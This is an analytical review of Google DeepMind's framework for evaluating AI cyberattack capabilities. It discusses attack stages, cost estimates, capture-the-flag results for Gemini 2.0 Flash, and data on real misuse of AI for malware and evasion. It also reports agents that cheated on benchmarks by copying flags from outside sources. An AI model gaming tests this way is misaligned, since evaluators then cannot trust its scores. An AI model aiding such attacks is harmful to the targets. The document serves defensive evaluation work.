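# Google DeepMind's Framework for Evaluating AI Cyberattack Capabilities

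## What the paper proposes and why it faults earlier tests

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities, including skill at breaking into computer systems. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, propose a way to choose such tests and interpret the results. They want to identify where in an attack a given model could save the attacker money and effort, and therefore where defenders should act first. They posted the first version of the paper on 14 March 2025 and a third, with different test results, on 21 April.

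They want the answers to serve two groups besides AI developers. Defenders with limited budgets could decide what to protect first, and red teams, specialists who attack an organisation's systems to find its weaknesses, could imitate attackers who use AI. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, a summary for general readers (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025), adds that security specialists already had well-tried frameworks for describing attacks, but none designed with AI-using attackers in mind. The paper adapts two of these frameworks.

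### An attack in seven stages

One framework, the attack chain, divides an intrusion into seven stages. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin, set it out in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, drawing on what the company's response team had seen between 2004 and 2010. One of their cases, a phishing email of March 2009 that seemed to come from an aerospace institute, shows how it works.

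| Stage | What the attacker does | The email of March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets | The attackers picked five recipients and copied a genuine document from the institute's website |
| Weaponization | Packs malicious code into something the target will open | They hid a program inside a file along with the document |
| Delivery | Gets the package to the target | They emailed it under the name of someone who really worked at the institute |
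| Exploitation | Gets the code to run, usually through a software flaw | Opening the file would trigger a flaw that the software's maker had not yet fixed |
| Installation | Leaves a program behind that keeps access open | The hidden program would install a backdoor |
| Command and control | Opens a channel for directing that program from outside | The backdoor would report to the attackers' server |
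| Actions on objectives | Does what the attack was for, most often stealing data | Defenders stopped the attack before it got this far |

An attacker has to get through every stage, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. Later that month the same attackers came back with a zero-day, a flaw that neither the software's maker nor the defenders knew about. The analysts blocked that attempt too, because the attackers had reused their old backdoor and a network address from an earlier email. Hutchins and colleagues explain that attackers must reuse tools and infrastructure for an intrusion to be economical, so defenders who force them to replace everything make the next attempt more expensive. The attack chain was therefore already partly a theory of attackers' costs, although they left modelling those costs to future research.

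Seven stages are too coarse for designing a test, because "installation" alone could mean dozens of different actions. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour run by the American non-profit MITRE, is more detailed. Most of its entries come from public reports of real incidents. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, separate tactics, which are an attacker's short-term goals (obtaining passwords, say), from techniques, which are the means of reaching them. They place the catalogue midway between broad models like the attack chain, which leave out individual actions, and databases of software flaws, which don't show when an attacker would use them. This level of detail lets a tester match a task to something attackers really do, and a defender match it to a countermeasure.

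The catalogue's first public release, in 2015, had 9 tactics and 96 techniques. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for enterprise systems alone, with new entries on the use of AI. Strom and colleagues warn defenders that covering every technique is unrealistic. Test writers can't cover them all either, so they need some principle for choosing among them.

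### Five kinds of test

Rodriguez and colleagues sort existing evaluations into five kinds. The most common is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), in which the model must obtain a hidden string, the flag, from a test system. A typical CTF poses one task or a short series of tasks in an isolated environment. Evaluators like the format because they can check whether an attempt worked by whether the model obtained the flag. Knowledge benchmarks are easier to run because evaluators only have to ask questions, often multiple-choice, and mark the answers. However, a model may have memorised the answers, and answering well does not show that it can carry out an attack.

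Uplift studies test people to measure how much using AI increases what attackers can do, or how fast and widely they can do it. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), which the paper cites, Meta recruited 62 of its employees, half of them experts in offensive security. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with the search engine and the model Llama 3 405b. Everyone had the model in the second hour, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of practice.

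A newer trial avoids that problem. For RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, researchers randomly assigned 157 participants to work with or without AI between September 2025 and January 2026. They found no statistically significant uplift. That finding soon became outdated. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI available by April 2026 had made offensive capabilities much more widely accessible, even to people without special expertise.

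Cyber ranges are simulated networks, more elaborate than a single CTF. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from Fudan University, includes eight networks modeled on those of companies, with 156 internal machines in total, or about 20 each. In forecasting studies, the remaining kind, researchers predict a model's effect on real operations, such as how much cheaper they will become or how often attackers will attempt them and succeed.

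### Missing stages and scores without instructions

The paper makes two objections to this body of work. The first is that evaluators have concentrated on finding and exploiting software flaws and have paid too little attention to how attackers avoid detection, disguise their code and keep their access once inside. Because an attack has to pass through every stage, this omission can lead evaluators to overestimate or underestimate how much a model helps attackers. A model that is excellent at exploitation may change little if attackers remain stuck at another stage, while a mediocre model may matter a great deal if it removes the one obstacle that was stopping them.

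Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) provide independent support for the objection in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They compared eleven widely used security benchmarks and found that the benchmarks still missed critical steps, including command and control and the chaining of several exploits.

The other objection is that defenders cannot tell from a score what they should do. The paper's example is a model that does very well on a reverse-engineering CTF, where the task is to work out how a program functions without its source code. Companies cannot tell from that score whether to buy technology that makes their software harder to reverse-engineer, whether to rewrite their incident response procedures, or whether the risk exists only in some niche.

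Test scores are a little more useful when they are in human working time, the unit UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, uses in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It estimates, for example, that a given model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. That is closer to a measure of an attacker's effort than the percentage of challenges solved is. But the institute restricts the claim to tasks like those in its "narrow cyber suite", and a defender still needs to know which part of an attack those tasks belong to.

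Both objections are strongest against CTFs and knowledge tests and weaker against uplift studies. Meta's researchers recorded whether participants completed each phase of an attack and how long each phase took, which is nearly the measurement that Rodriguez and colleagues ask for. Forecasting studies, as the paper describes them, directly predict cost reductions. Earlier work lacked a systematic way to decide which attack stages to evaluate like this.

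### The cost collapse argument

The authors' answer is to measure costs. Their reasoning, under the heading of "cost collapse", runs as follows.

1. Some stages of an advanced attack demand a great deal of time, expertise, special tools and infrastructure. Finding a zero-day can take expert analysts months.
2. These expenses have worked as a barrier, leaving sophisticated attacks to skilled and well-funded groups.
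3. AI may automate much of the work at those stages and so make them cheap.
4. The main cyber risk from advanced models is therefore a large fall in the cost of stages that used to be expensive, or that less capable attackers could not manage at all.
5. Evaluators should accordingly measure how far a model changes the cost of each stage.

Making the stages of a cyberattack easier or less expensive would help attackers in at least two ways. People who lacked the skill for an advanced attack could attempt one, which the paper calls capability uplift. Groups that already had the skill could hit more targets in less time, which the paper calls throughput uplift.

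The historical premise is plausible. Zhuo and colleagues also hold that a shortage of skilled labour has long limited attackers to a few valuable targets or to generic automated attacks on many. Nobody has attackers' own records to check this against, and Rodriguez and colleagues rely on expert judgement to estimate what each stage of an attack costs.

Making one stage of an attack easier does not necessarily make the whole attack much easier. If a stage takes a fifth of an attacker's total resources, a model that removes that work saves only a fifth of the total, because the other stages take as much as before. The effect is much larger if the attacker could not otherwise complete the stage, since a previously impossible attack becomes possible. To apply the argument, an evaluator has to know which situation holds, and that depends on the attacker as much as on the model.

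If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker who can keep trying pays *c*/*p* per success on average. At a hypothetical $2 an attempt, a model that succeeds one time in twenty costs $40 per success. Such a model would look like a failure on a test, but a criminal with thousands of possible targets might find it a bargain. Zhuo and colleagues likewise argue that agents can be profitable without being expert hackers.

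However, the formula includes only the price of the attempts. Hutchins and colleagues based their defence on another drawback for the attacker, which is that every repeated attempt gives defenders something to recognise. Zhuo and colleagues reply in effect that AI agents can vary their methods between attempts. How much a failed attempt sets back an attacker who uses AI, beyond the money spent, is an important open question.

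### A basket of cyber goods

To track these costs, the paper borrows a method from the measurement of inflation. Statisticians cannot follow every price in an economy, so they choose a basket of goods that represents what households buy and record its price over time. Rodriguez and colleagues propose a "basket of cyber goods" made up of typical attacks, which they selected partly by studying over 12,000 attempts to misuse AI. The cost of each attack is what an attacker needs to complete its stages. When a new model appears, evaluators would estimate how far it lowers these costs, and for which stages.

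The analogy is useful because a common basket lets evaluators compare models, and its contents have to reflect attacks that matter rather than whatever puzzles are at hand. But price indices become outdated when shoppers switch to cheaper goods or new products appear, and a basket of attacks has the same problem. Attackers would also switch to whatever became cheaper, and a list based on past incidents will omit any attack that only AI makes practical. The basket is therefore meant to evolve and to include expected trends. Testers also have to infer attackers' costs from experiments, since these aren't displayed as shop prices are.

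### What better-chosen tasks can repair

The paper's own benchmark consists of 50 new capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), on which the team tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model receives a goal, a description of the environment and a command line, and it succeeds if it finds the flag. Because the paper itself uses CTFs, its objection to "ad hoc" testing is best read as an objection to how evaluators choose CTFs and what they conclude from them, rather than to the format itself.

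Choosing tasks by bottleneck, meaning a stage that is a major hurdle for the attacker, does help, because it makes testers examine neglected stages and ties each score to a specific stage of an attack. In the reverse-engineering example, the paper's analysis lists the development of new malware as a bottleneck and reverse engineering as one of the skills it requires. A high score would then be evidence that malware could become cheaper to develop, which would give a defender a reason to look at malware detection first. The score still wouldn't settle what the defender should buy, but it would be far more useful than a bare percentage.

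Choosing different tasks cannot fix the small scale of CTFs. Rodriguez and colleagues object that common CTFs present a single machine or a handful of targets, while a company network may have hundreds or thousands of machines for an attacker to search through and rank. Yet they deliberately confined their own exploitation challenges to a single service, machine, protocol or application. They reasoned, soundly, that in a larger environment the model might get in with a stolen password, and the test would no longer measure exploitation. Their network simulations do connect several devices, which brings them closer to the scale of a company network, but they are still smaller.

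Success on separate tasks also doesn't show that a model can carry out a whole attack. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports that the leading models of the time had near-perfect scores on beginner-level challenges but significant limitations in realistic scenarios that required many steps. *AgentCyberRange* concludes that evaluators need open, end-to-end tests in cyber ranges to observe new offensive abilities. Evaluators can use a bottleneck analysis to decide what to put in such a range, but they still need to run the tests.

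### The procedure in four steps

The framework has four steps. Evaluators first choose a set of attacks that represents current and expected threats. They then look for the bottlenecks in each attack, considering how much time, effort and knowledge a stage requires and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. Next they write tests for those stages and run the model on them, ideally recording how much AI speeds up the work or makes it more reliable. Finally they combine the results into a cost differential score, possibly giving more weight to common or critical attacks. The paper proposes this score as an overall measure of how much a model could lower attackers' costs.

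## Choosing representative attacks and finding their costly stages

Before testing, an evaluator who follows the framework has to choose attacks that represent the rest and decide which of their stages demand enough of an attacker's resources to be worth testing. Both choices require judgement, and the meaning of every later score depends on them.

### Where the attacks came from

The source that Rodriguez and colleagues mention most is a Google Threat Intelligence Group catalogue of over 12,000 attempts, from more than 20 countries, to use AI in cyberattacks. For attacks in general, with or without AI, they used records from Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for clients. They also used a public database of major incidents, which they attribute to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Their bibliography links to a different database,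 at the University of Maryland, so anyone repeating the exercise should look at both. Their other sources were security companies' published analyses and conversations with experts from industry and universities.

The 12,000 attempts are evidence of what attackers ask AI for, rather than of which attacks happen and how much damage they do, which Mandiant's records and the incident database cover. Many of the paper's examples are mundane. Attackers looked up published software flaws, asked for help with scripts and, in one case, had trouble with character encoding. The paper lists brainstorming for a public relations campaign under weaponization. Its main text doesn't define an attempt, so a single question to a chatbot might count as much as a month of work.

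### What Google could observe

A more serious limit of the misuse data is that they cover only activity Google could see. The paper cites as their source the research behind Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), which examined how government-backed hackers and propaganda groups used the Gemini web app. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget, a technology news site, that this research was done during 2024. It could include only attackers who used Gemini and belonged to groups Google already tracked.

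That probably excluded some of the most careful attackers. Google saw more than 20 Chinese groups using Gemini, more than ten Iranian and nine North Korean, but only three Russian. Google Threat Intelligence Group suggested that Russian groups might be avoiding Western platforms to escape monitoring, running models on their own computers, or using other companies' chatbots.

The 2025 report also has little on criminals, and what it has comes largely from underground forums and press reports. Yet financially motivated groups made up 55% of the clusters of hostile activity that Mandiant observed in 2024, and espionage groups 8%, according to Google's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026). Gemini data can also miss criminals who use other AI models. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described criminals who had planned to attack many targets through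 a zero-day, with an exploit that Google believes they developed with AI. Google doesn't think the AI was Gemini. Its analysts inferred the use of AI from the style of the code.

Data from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, look quite different. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used MITRE ATT&CK to classify the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, and 84% had sought help with evading defences. Google's government-backed users had mostly wanted research, debugging and written content. Some of the difference must be due to time, since models improved a great deal between the two studies. But 80% of the accounts in Anthropic's sample had misused Claude Code, a programming tool, so many of them would be expected to ask for programs. Anthropic also selected accounts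 whose activity it knew in enough detail to classify. An evaluator who started from Anthropic's sample might well choose a different basket of attacks.

Even a complete record of misuse wouldn't show which uses matter most. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network), so a tally of requests would put it near the bottom of the list. Yet those accounts averaged 56.4 on Anthropic's 100-point risk scale, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

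### Three criteria and seven archetypes

Rodriguez and colleagues chose attack types by how common they are in real incidents, how severe their consequences can be, and how likely they are to benefit substantially from emerging AI. Severity covers financial loss, disruption of services, damage to reputation and the sensitivity of any stolen data. They applied these criteria together but give no rule for weighing them against each other, so another team could reasonably arrive at a different list from the same data.

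Google DeepMind's framework has seven attack archetypes. For most of them, an appendix lists the main hurdles an attacker faces and ways AI might help.

| Archetype | What the attacker does | Main hurdles |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Tricks people into opening a file, following a link or revealing a password | Researching the target; preparing the file or link; delivering it |
| Malware | Runs hostile software, such as ransomware, on victims' machines | Writing it; spreading it; avoiding detection; keeping it in place; communicating with it covertly |
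| Denial of service | Floods a website or network until it stops working | Generating enough traffic; getting past filters; sustaining the attack; staying anonymous |
| Man-in-the-middle | Intercepts messages between two parties and may alter them | Getting between the parties; coping with encryption; analysing traffic as it passes; staying unnoticed |
| SQL injection | Sends commands to a database through a website's input fields | Finding a weak field; getting past filters; automating slow manual work |
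| Zero-day attack | Exploits a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about | Finding the flaw; building a reliable exploit; keeping it secret; striking before there is a fix |
| Cross-site scripting | Plants code in a website so that it runs in visitors' browsers | None listed |

The paper leaves cross-site scripting, in the last row, out of both its list of hurdles and its chart of estimates for where current AI could cut costs. Its bottleneck analysis therefore covers six archetypes.

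The archetypes also overlap. Phishing and SQL injection are ways of getting in, malware is a tool, and "zero-day" describes the flaw that an attacker exploits. The paper's example of a zero-day attack is Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and its examples of phishing include a ransomware attack on the lender LoanDepot. The overlap does little harm if the list is only a source of ideas for tests, but an evaluator who weighted the archetypes by how often they occur when calculating the cost differential score would count some attacks twice.

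The list only partly fits newer data on prevalence. Google reports that attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, by voice phishing in 11%, and by email phishing in 6%, down from 14% a year earlier. SecurityWeek, reporting the same data, adds access left over from an earlier compromise (10%) and stolen credentials (9%). Neither is named among the seven archetypes, although together they are more common than both kinds of phishing combined. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* also ranks software flaws first, at 31% of breaches, and reports that stolen credentials had ranked first until then. The list therefore lacked an archetype for what was, by Verizon's count, the most common way in when Rodriguez and colleagues drew it up. Their benchmark does include a task involving valid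 accounts, which partly makes up for this.

The third criterion is the most questionable because it favours attacks that Google DeepMind already expected AI to make easier, partly because of the 12,000 attempts. If statisticians filled a price index with goods they expected to become cheaper, the index would probably fall even if prices in general stayed level. Similarly, a high cost differential score for this set of attacks wouldn't show that AI had made cyberattacks in general much cheaper.

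Choosing attacks that AI is likely to affect is a defensible way to set up an early warning, because testing time is scarce. But evaluators won't notice if AI turns out to help with an attack they left out. They could guard against this by adding a few common attacks to the basket, whether or not anyone expects AI to help with them.

### Ten experts price thirteen attacks

The list of hurdles doesn't show how much each one costs. To estimate this, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten Google security experts about 13 high-impact attacks since 2010, in a survey described in an appendix to the April version. For each stage of an attack, the experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a median Google expert would have needed without AI. Two experts reviewed each of seven attacks, one expert reviewed each of the other six, and a consensus round followed. To combine days and money,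 they priced labour at a salary of $500,000 a year.

A stage counts as a bottleneck in an attack if it takes at least 10% of the estimated resources. The average shares were as follows.

| Stage | Average share of estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Weaponization | 35.94% |
| Reconnaissance | 19.20% |
| Actions on objectives | 17.60% |
| Exploitation | 9.82% |
| Delivery | 8.30% |
| Command and control | 6.40% |
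| Installation | 3.20% |

The average shares add up to 100.46%, so at least one must be slightly off, though not by enough to matter. Four of them are below 10%, which would be impossible if each average covered only the attacks in which that stage was a bottleneck. The averages must also include attacks in which the stage's share was small. Installation may therefore have been a bottleneck in one or two attacks despite its average of 3.20%.

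The figure for actions on objectives depends heavily on the SolarWinds attack, which was discovered in 2020. Hackers had hidden a backdoor in an update to widely used network software, then spied on selected customers who installed it. If the averages weight all 13 attacks equally, this last stage made up about 97% of the estimated cost of SolarWinds, or $6.6 million, which is about 13 years of an expert's salary at the survey's rate. So large a share is plausible because much of the work in such an operation is searching one organisation's network after another without being noticed.

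Without SolarWinds, the average for actions on objectives drops to about 11%, just above the cutoff, while exploitation rises from 9.82% to slightly more than 10%. With so few cases, one attack can decide whether a stage falls above or below the cutoff. The top of the ranking is more stable, with weaponization still far ahead at about 39% and reconnaissance rising to about 21%.

The cost estimates are uncertain. Only one expert reviewed six of the cases, so we can't tell how much another would have disagreed, and in the other cases, a consensus round hides disagreement among the reviewers. The experts also knew how the attacks had turned out, which makes it easy to leave out dead ends, such as months spent looking for flaws in the wrong program.

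The assumed salary affects each stage's share of the total cost because attackers also buy things, such as servers and stolen data. If labour were their only expense, the shares would be the same at any wage, but a high wage makes these purchases a smaller part of the total. Suppose one stage takes ten days of work and another takes two days and $10,000 of equipment. At $2,000 a day, roughly what the survey assumes, the first stage costs $20,000 and the second $14,000. For a criminal who earns $200 a day, the first costs $2,000 and the second $10,400. The survey may therefore understate the share of the cost that comes from stages in which poorly paid attackers have to buy things.

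### What a cheaper stage saves

The shares allow a simple calculation that is not in the paper. If stage *i* takes a share *s*ᵢ of the original cost and AI reduces the cost of that stage by a fraction *r*ᵢ, then

total saving = *s*₁*r*₁ + *s*₂*r*₂ + … + *s*₇*r*₇

Weaponization is the most expensive stage, at 35.94% of the attack's total cost, so a model that halves the cost of weaponization saves about 18% of the total. An attacker with a fixed budget could then afford about 22% more attacks. A model that fully automates the two cheapest stages, installation and command and control, and makes them free saves 3.20% + 6.40%, or 9.6%, which is only a little more than half as much.

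The framework associates evasion mainly with installation and command and control, so operational security, where the tested model scored comparatively well, appears to bear on less than a tenth of the cost. That surely undervalues it. Staying hidden matters mainly because an attacker who gets caught fails, and the total cost doesn't account for failure.

### Where the sum misleads

The calculation applies best to an attacker who could already perform every stage, has one target, and succeeds as often with AI as without it, but many attackers do not meet all three conditions.

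The cost collapse argument is strongest for attackers who can't perform one of the stages at all. The survey can't measure that case because it assumes a median Google expert, who can perform every stage at some cost. Help with installation is worth far more than 3.20% to a novice who doesn't know how to keep access to a machine.

Attackers who cannot break into a network themselves can also buy access to one that has already been hacked, and the market for such access is busy. SecurityWeek reports that the median time between one group's break-in and the handover to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds by 2025, in many cases probably because the first group delivered the second group's malware automatically. For the buyer, the early stages of an attack cost whatever the seller charges, so AI saves the buyer money on these stages only if it lowers that price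 or lets the buyer do without the seller.

Repeating an attack also changes each stage's share of the total cost. Suppose a piece of malware costs $90,000 to write and $10 per victim to deliver and run. With one victim, writing the malware is almost the entire cost, so a model that halves it nearly halves the total. With 100,000 victims, delivery and operation cost $1 million, and writing the malware is only about 8% of the total, so halving it saves about 4%. A criminal who attacks at this scale would gain far more from a model that lowered the cost per victim. The survey covers the costs of individual historical attacks, so it can't be used to estimate that gain.

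The cost per success also depends on the chance of success, which doesn't change the total cost of an attack. If an attacker saves 18% by letting a model write the malware, but the result is easier to detect and the success rate falls from 50% to 40%, the cost per success rises slightly.

Adding up separate stages also leaves out the work of joining them together. In the study by Guru and colleagues, the account with the highest risk score used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. The highest-scoring account's operator differed by using software that let Claude carry out one stage after another with little human direction.

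Better cost estimates could fix several of these faults, but *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that a risk assessment also has to consider whether attackers will adopt a capability and how much harm they could do with it. For example, a criminal group that already makes good money may not change its methods to save 10%.

### Exceptional attacks and common ones

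The two steps don't fit together well, because Rodriguez and colleagues first looked for attack types that are common as well as severe, but then estimated the costs of 13 attacks that were notable for their impact. The resulting figures for each stage's share of the cost fit a major espionage operation better than routine phishing or SQL injection, in which an attacker may use a ready-made tool against thousands of targets and do hardly any reconnaissance on each.

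So far, attackers seem to use AI mainly for familiar techniques. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, an article on Verizon's yearly data breach report, reports that under 2.5% of AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. There is still a case for studying exceptional attacks, since they do the kind of damage a developer most needs to anticipate, but a basket meant to represent common attacks should take its cost shares from common attacks.

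Google could do this with material it already has. Its experts could take several ordinary cases of each archetype from Mandiant's records and estimate their costs using the wages and skills of a typical criminal, separating one-time costs from the cost of each additional target. This would take more work than the original survey, but Google has since used cost estimates of this kind in safety decisions about Gemini, so those estimates should be based on a broader set of attacks than 13 famous ones.

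## Testing a model and interpreting its scores

The framework's third step calls for tests of the costly stages of an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, a company that tests AI models for security risks and is now called Irregular (*Introducing Frontier AI Security*).

### Fifty challenges and one way to pass

There are three types of challenge. In vulnerability detection and exploitation, the model must find a flaw in software and exploit it. In evasion challenges, it must complete a task without alerting monitoring software. In network attack simulations, it must reach a broader goal across several simulated devices, which usually means combining skills such as reconnaissance and programming.

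The paper's table of representative techniques has 32 entries. Eight are for exploitation, which according to the paper other evaluators overemphasise, and only three are for installation. No entry involves deceiving a person or flooding a website with traffic, although phishing and denial of service are two of the seven attack archetypes.

It is unclear how far the bottleneck analysis shaped the tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues write in the body of the paper that they developed the challenges with Pattern Labs, but in the abstract that they "identified and utilized" outside evaluations. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on a later family of models, describes 48 challenges from an outside vendor that Google mapped to the framework. Irregular lists the same three types, with nearly the same definitions of difficulty, in a general description of its platform. Google probably fitted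 the vendor's kinds of task to its list of bottlenecks rather than deriving each task from a bottleneck.

The model worked through a harness, software that gave it instructions and tools and returned the results of its actions. The model had 30 interactions per attempt, each limited to one command.

An attempt succeeded if the flag appeared in a command, in a command's output or in the model's own text. According to Irregular, the flag is an unguessable string, usually of random characters, somewhere in the test environment. A model passes even if it got the flag through a shortcut that the designers had overlooked. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) makes the general point that a record of an agent's actions can show which solutions it earned, while success counts can't.

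### Why unpublished tasks matter

A model can do well on a published challenge without hacking anything, because it may have memorised the solution in training or, if it has web access, may look it up.

In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) studied both problems. They ran three models, each in two harnesses, on 180 published challenges and on new ones from five live competitions. The success rate was 14.4% on the published challenges and 6.3% on the live ones. The live challenges may have been harder, so this gap alone doesn't prove memorisation. In another experiment on the published challenges, they told two of the models not to use anything they already knew about the challenges. Successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This drop is better evidence of memorisation, although the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using legitimate knowledge.

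Web access had a larger effect, raising one agent's success rate on the published challenges from 12.59% to 24.07%. The researchers found 71 cheating attempts in the logs, and in 63 of these the agent directly copied the flag from an outside source.

Google therefore had good reason to use unpublished tasks, but this means outsiders can't rerun the test, check the difficulty ratings or see how similar the tasks are to one another.

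### What Gemini 2.0 Flash solved

The experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges, according to the April version of the paper.

| Difficulty | What a challenge demands | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Following simple instructions | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | Exploiting a common kind of flaw in a new setting | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | Several steps, such as combining two flaws | 4 of 28 |
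| Hard | Several different insights and a substantial amount of work to apply them | 1 of 12 |

Irregular's platform also has an "expert" level, meant to challenge top specialists, but none of the 50 challenges are at that level, so even a perfect score would not have shown the limit of a model's abilities. Models soon got much closer to a perfect score. By July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved half of the hard challenges in Google's 48-task set, and Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reports that some later models have solved most of Irregular's separate set of tasks, including hard ones.

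The March version of the paper has different figures. Its text reports 12 solved challenges, including six of the eight easy ones and none of the hard ones, but its table lists nine successes, one of them on a hard challenge. Adding the two strawman tasks gives 11, the April total, so the April figures are probably a correction and are the better ones to cite. The difference of one challenge in the total matters less than whether the model solved a hard one, because only a score of zero on the hard challenges would suggest a clear limit to its abilities.

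Many of the model's failures came from getting the syntax of commands wrong or inventing parameters. These errors did the most harm in long tasks. If a model gets each command right 95% of the time, it gets 20 in a row right only 36% of the time. At 99% per command, that rises to 82%. The model's chances in the test were better than this calculation suggests, since it could read an error message and try again, but each retry used up one of its 30 interactions.

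The model's other main weakness was strategy. It tended to use generic approaches or keep trying small variations of something that wasn't working. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute many of its failures at exploitation to generic strategies.

The researchers concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that current AI mainly increased the speed and scale of attacks. Flynn and colleagues wrote more broadly that present-day models "in isolation" were unlikely to enable breakthroughs.

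The test is reasonable evidence that Gemini 2.0 Flash could not do much by itself with this harness and 30 commands. It is much weaker evidence about AI in general at the time, since the team tested only one model, and one of Google's faster and cheaper ones. The test also left out human help. Someone with modest skills, the kind of attacker the cost collapse argument is about, could have corrected the syntax errors. The team reports no measurements of speed or scale, so the conclusion about them has to rest on the record of real misuse attempts.

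### How strong is the evidence on evasion?

The paper's most distinctive finding is that AI shows particular promise in areas that other evaluators neglect, such as evading detection and keeping access to a compromised system. The evidence is the breakdown of scores by skill, where the highest score is for operational security (staying undetected and unidentified during and after an attack).

| Skill | Reported solve rate | Likely count | Approximate 95% interval |
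|---|---|---|---|
| Operational security | 40% | 6 of 15 | 20% to 64% |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 | 2% to 43% |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 | 1% to 28% |

The counts are inferred, because Rodriguez and colleagues give only percentages for each skill. If each challenge belongs to one group, these fractions match all four percentages and add up to 11 out of 50, which would be unlikely if they were wrong. However, Irregular writes that each challenge tests "one or more" capabilities, so each challenge would have to be grouped by its main skill.

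The rates are imprecise because there are so few tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), are too narrow on small tests. The table instead uses Wilson intervals, which they recommend. The interval for operational security overlaps with all the others.

Even the range of 20% to 64% is too narrow, because the calculation treats the 15 tasks as independent. Six of the nine successes in the March table are on evasion tasks, and those six tasks are variants of two basic ones. A model that can solve one variant will probably solve the next, so these successes provide much less information than six unrelated ones would. Bowyer and colleagues found that, on small tests with groups of related questions, even the standard correction for such groups gives inaccurate intervals.

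A rough check is to count the six successes as two and assume the nine failures were all on unrelated tasks. Operational security would then score 2 out of 11, or 18%, with an interval of 5% to 48%, and rank below malware development. The failures may also have been related to one another, which would make the score higher, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the tasks.

Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model may have done better at operational security because those tasks depended less on long sequences of perfect syntax. If so, the result may be due more to the length of the tasks than to any particular skill at avoiding detection.

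The paper also includes reconnaissance among the neglected areas where AI shows "significant potential", although the model apparently solved only one of nine reconnaissance tasks. Attackers' actual use of AI for research supports that claim better than the test does. The evasion scores are a good reason to test more thoroughly with varied tasks, but they aren't enough to show that AI helps more with evasion than with other parts of an attack.

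### One success is enough

The number of solved challenges also depends on how many tries the model gets. The March version reports 209 successes in 1,270 runs, or about 25 runs per challenge. A challenge presumably counted as solved if any run succeeded, the rule *Gemini 2.5* gives for Google's later tests.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

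1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and a 93% chance in 25.

Counting a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds is a sensible way to find out whether a model can solve it at all, and real attackers can often try more than once. But this rule makes models difficult to compare, because a model can score higher simply by having more attempts. In the tests that *Gemini 2.5* describes, Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge and the other models 10 to 30. A task that a model solves 2% of the time has an 18% chance of counting as solved after ten attempts and a 64% chance after 50.

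The rule also discards information the framework needs. A task solved once in 25 attempts counts the same as one solved every time, even though each success takes 25 times as many attempts. Gemini 2.0 Flash seems to have been fairly reliable at the tasks it could do. If every challenge had the same number of runs, the 11 it solved had about 280 runs in total, and its 209 successes would be a rate of about 75%. That average could still hide a few lucky successes, and it combines the March run totals with the April count. Success rates for each challenge would have been more useful than the count alone.

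### The missing cost differential score

In the fourth step, evaluators are supposed to combine several measurements into a cost differential score:

- how long the task takes with AI compared with a person or ordinary tools
- how often the AI succeeds
- how much expertise the user still needs, perhaps judged by how complex the prompts have to be
- how well the AI can repeat the task against many targets

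Rodriguez and colleagues report solve rates and a heatmap of possible cost reductions, but no overall score. The heatmap has no numbers, and it includes rows for phishing and denial of service, which none of the listed techniques test directly. At least part of it must therefore come from judgement rather than measured performance.

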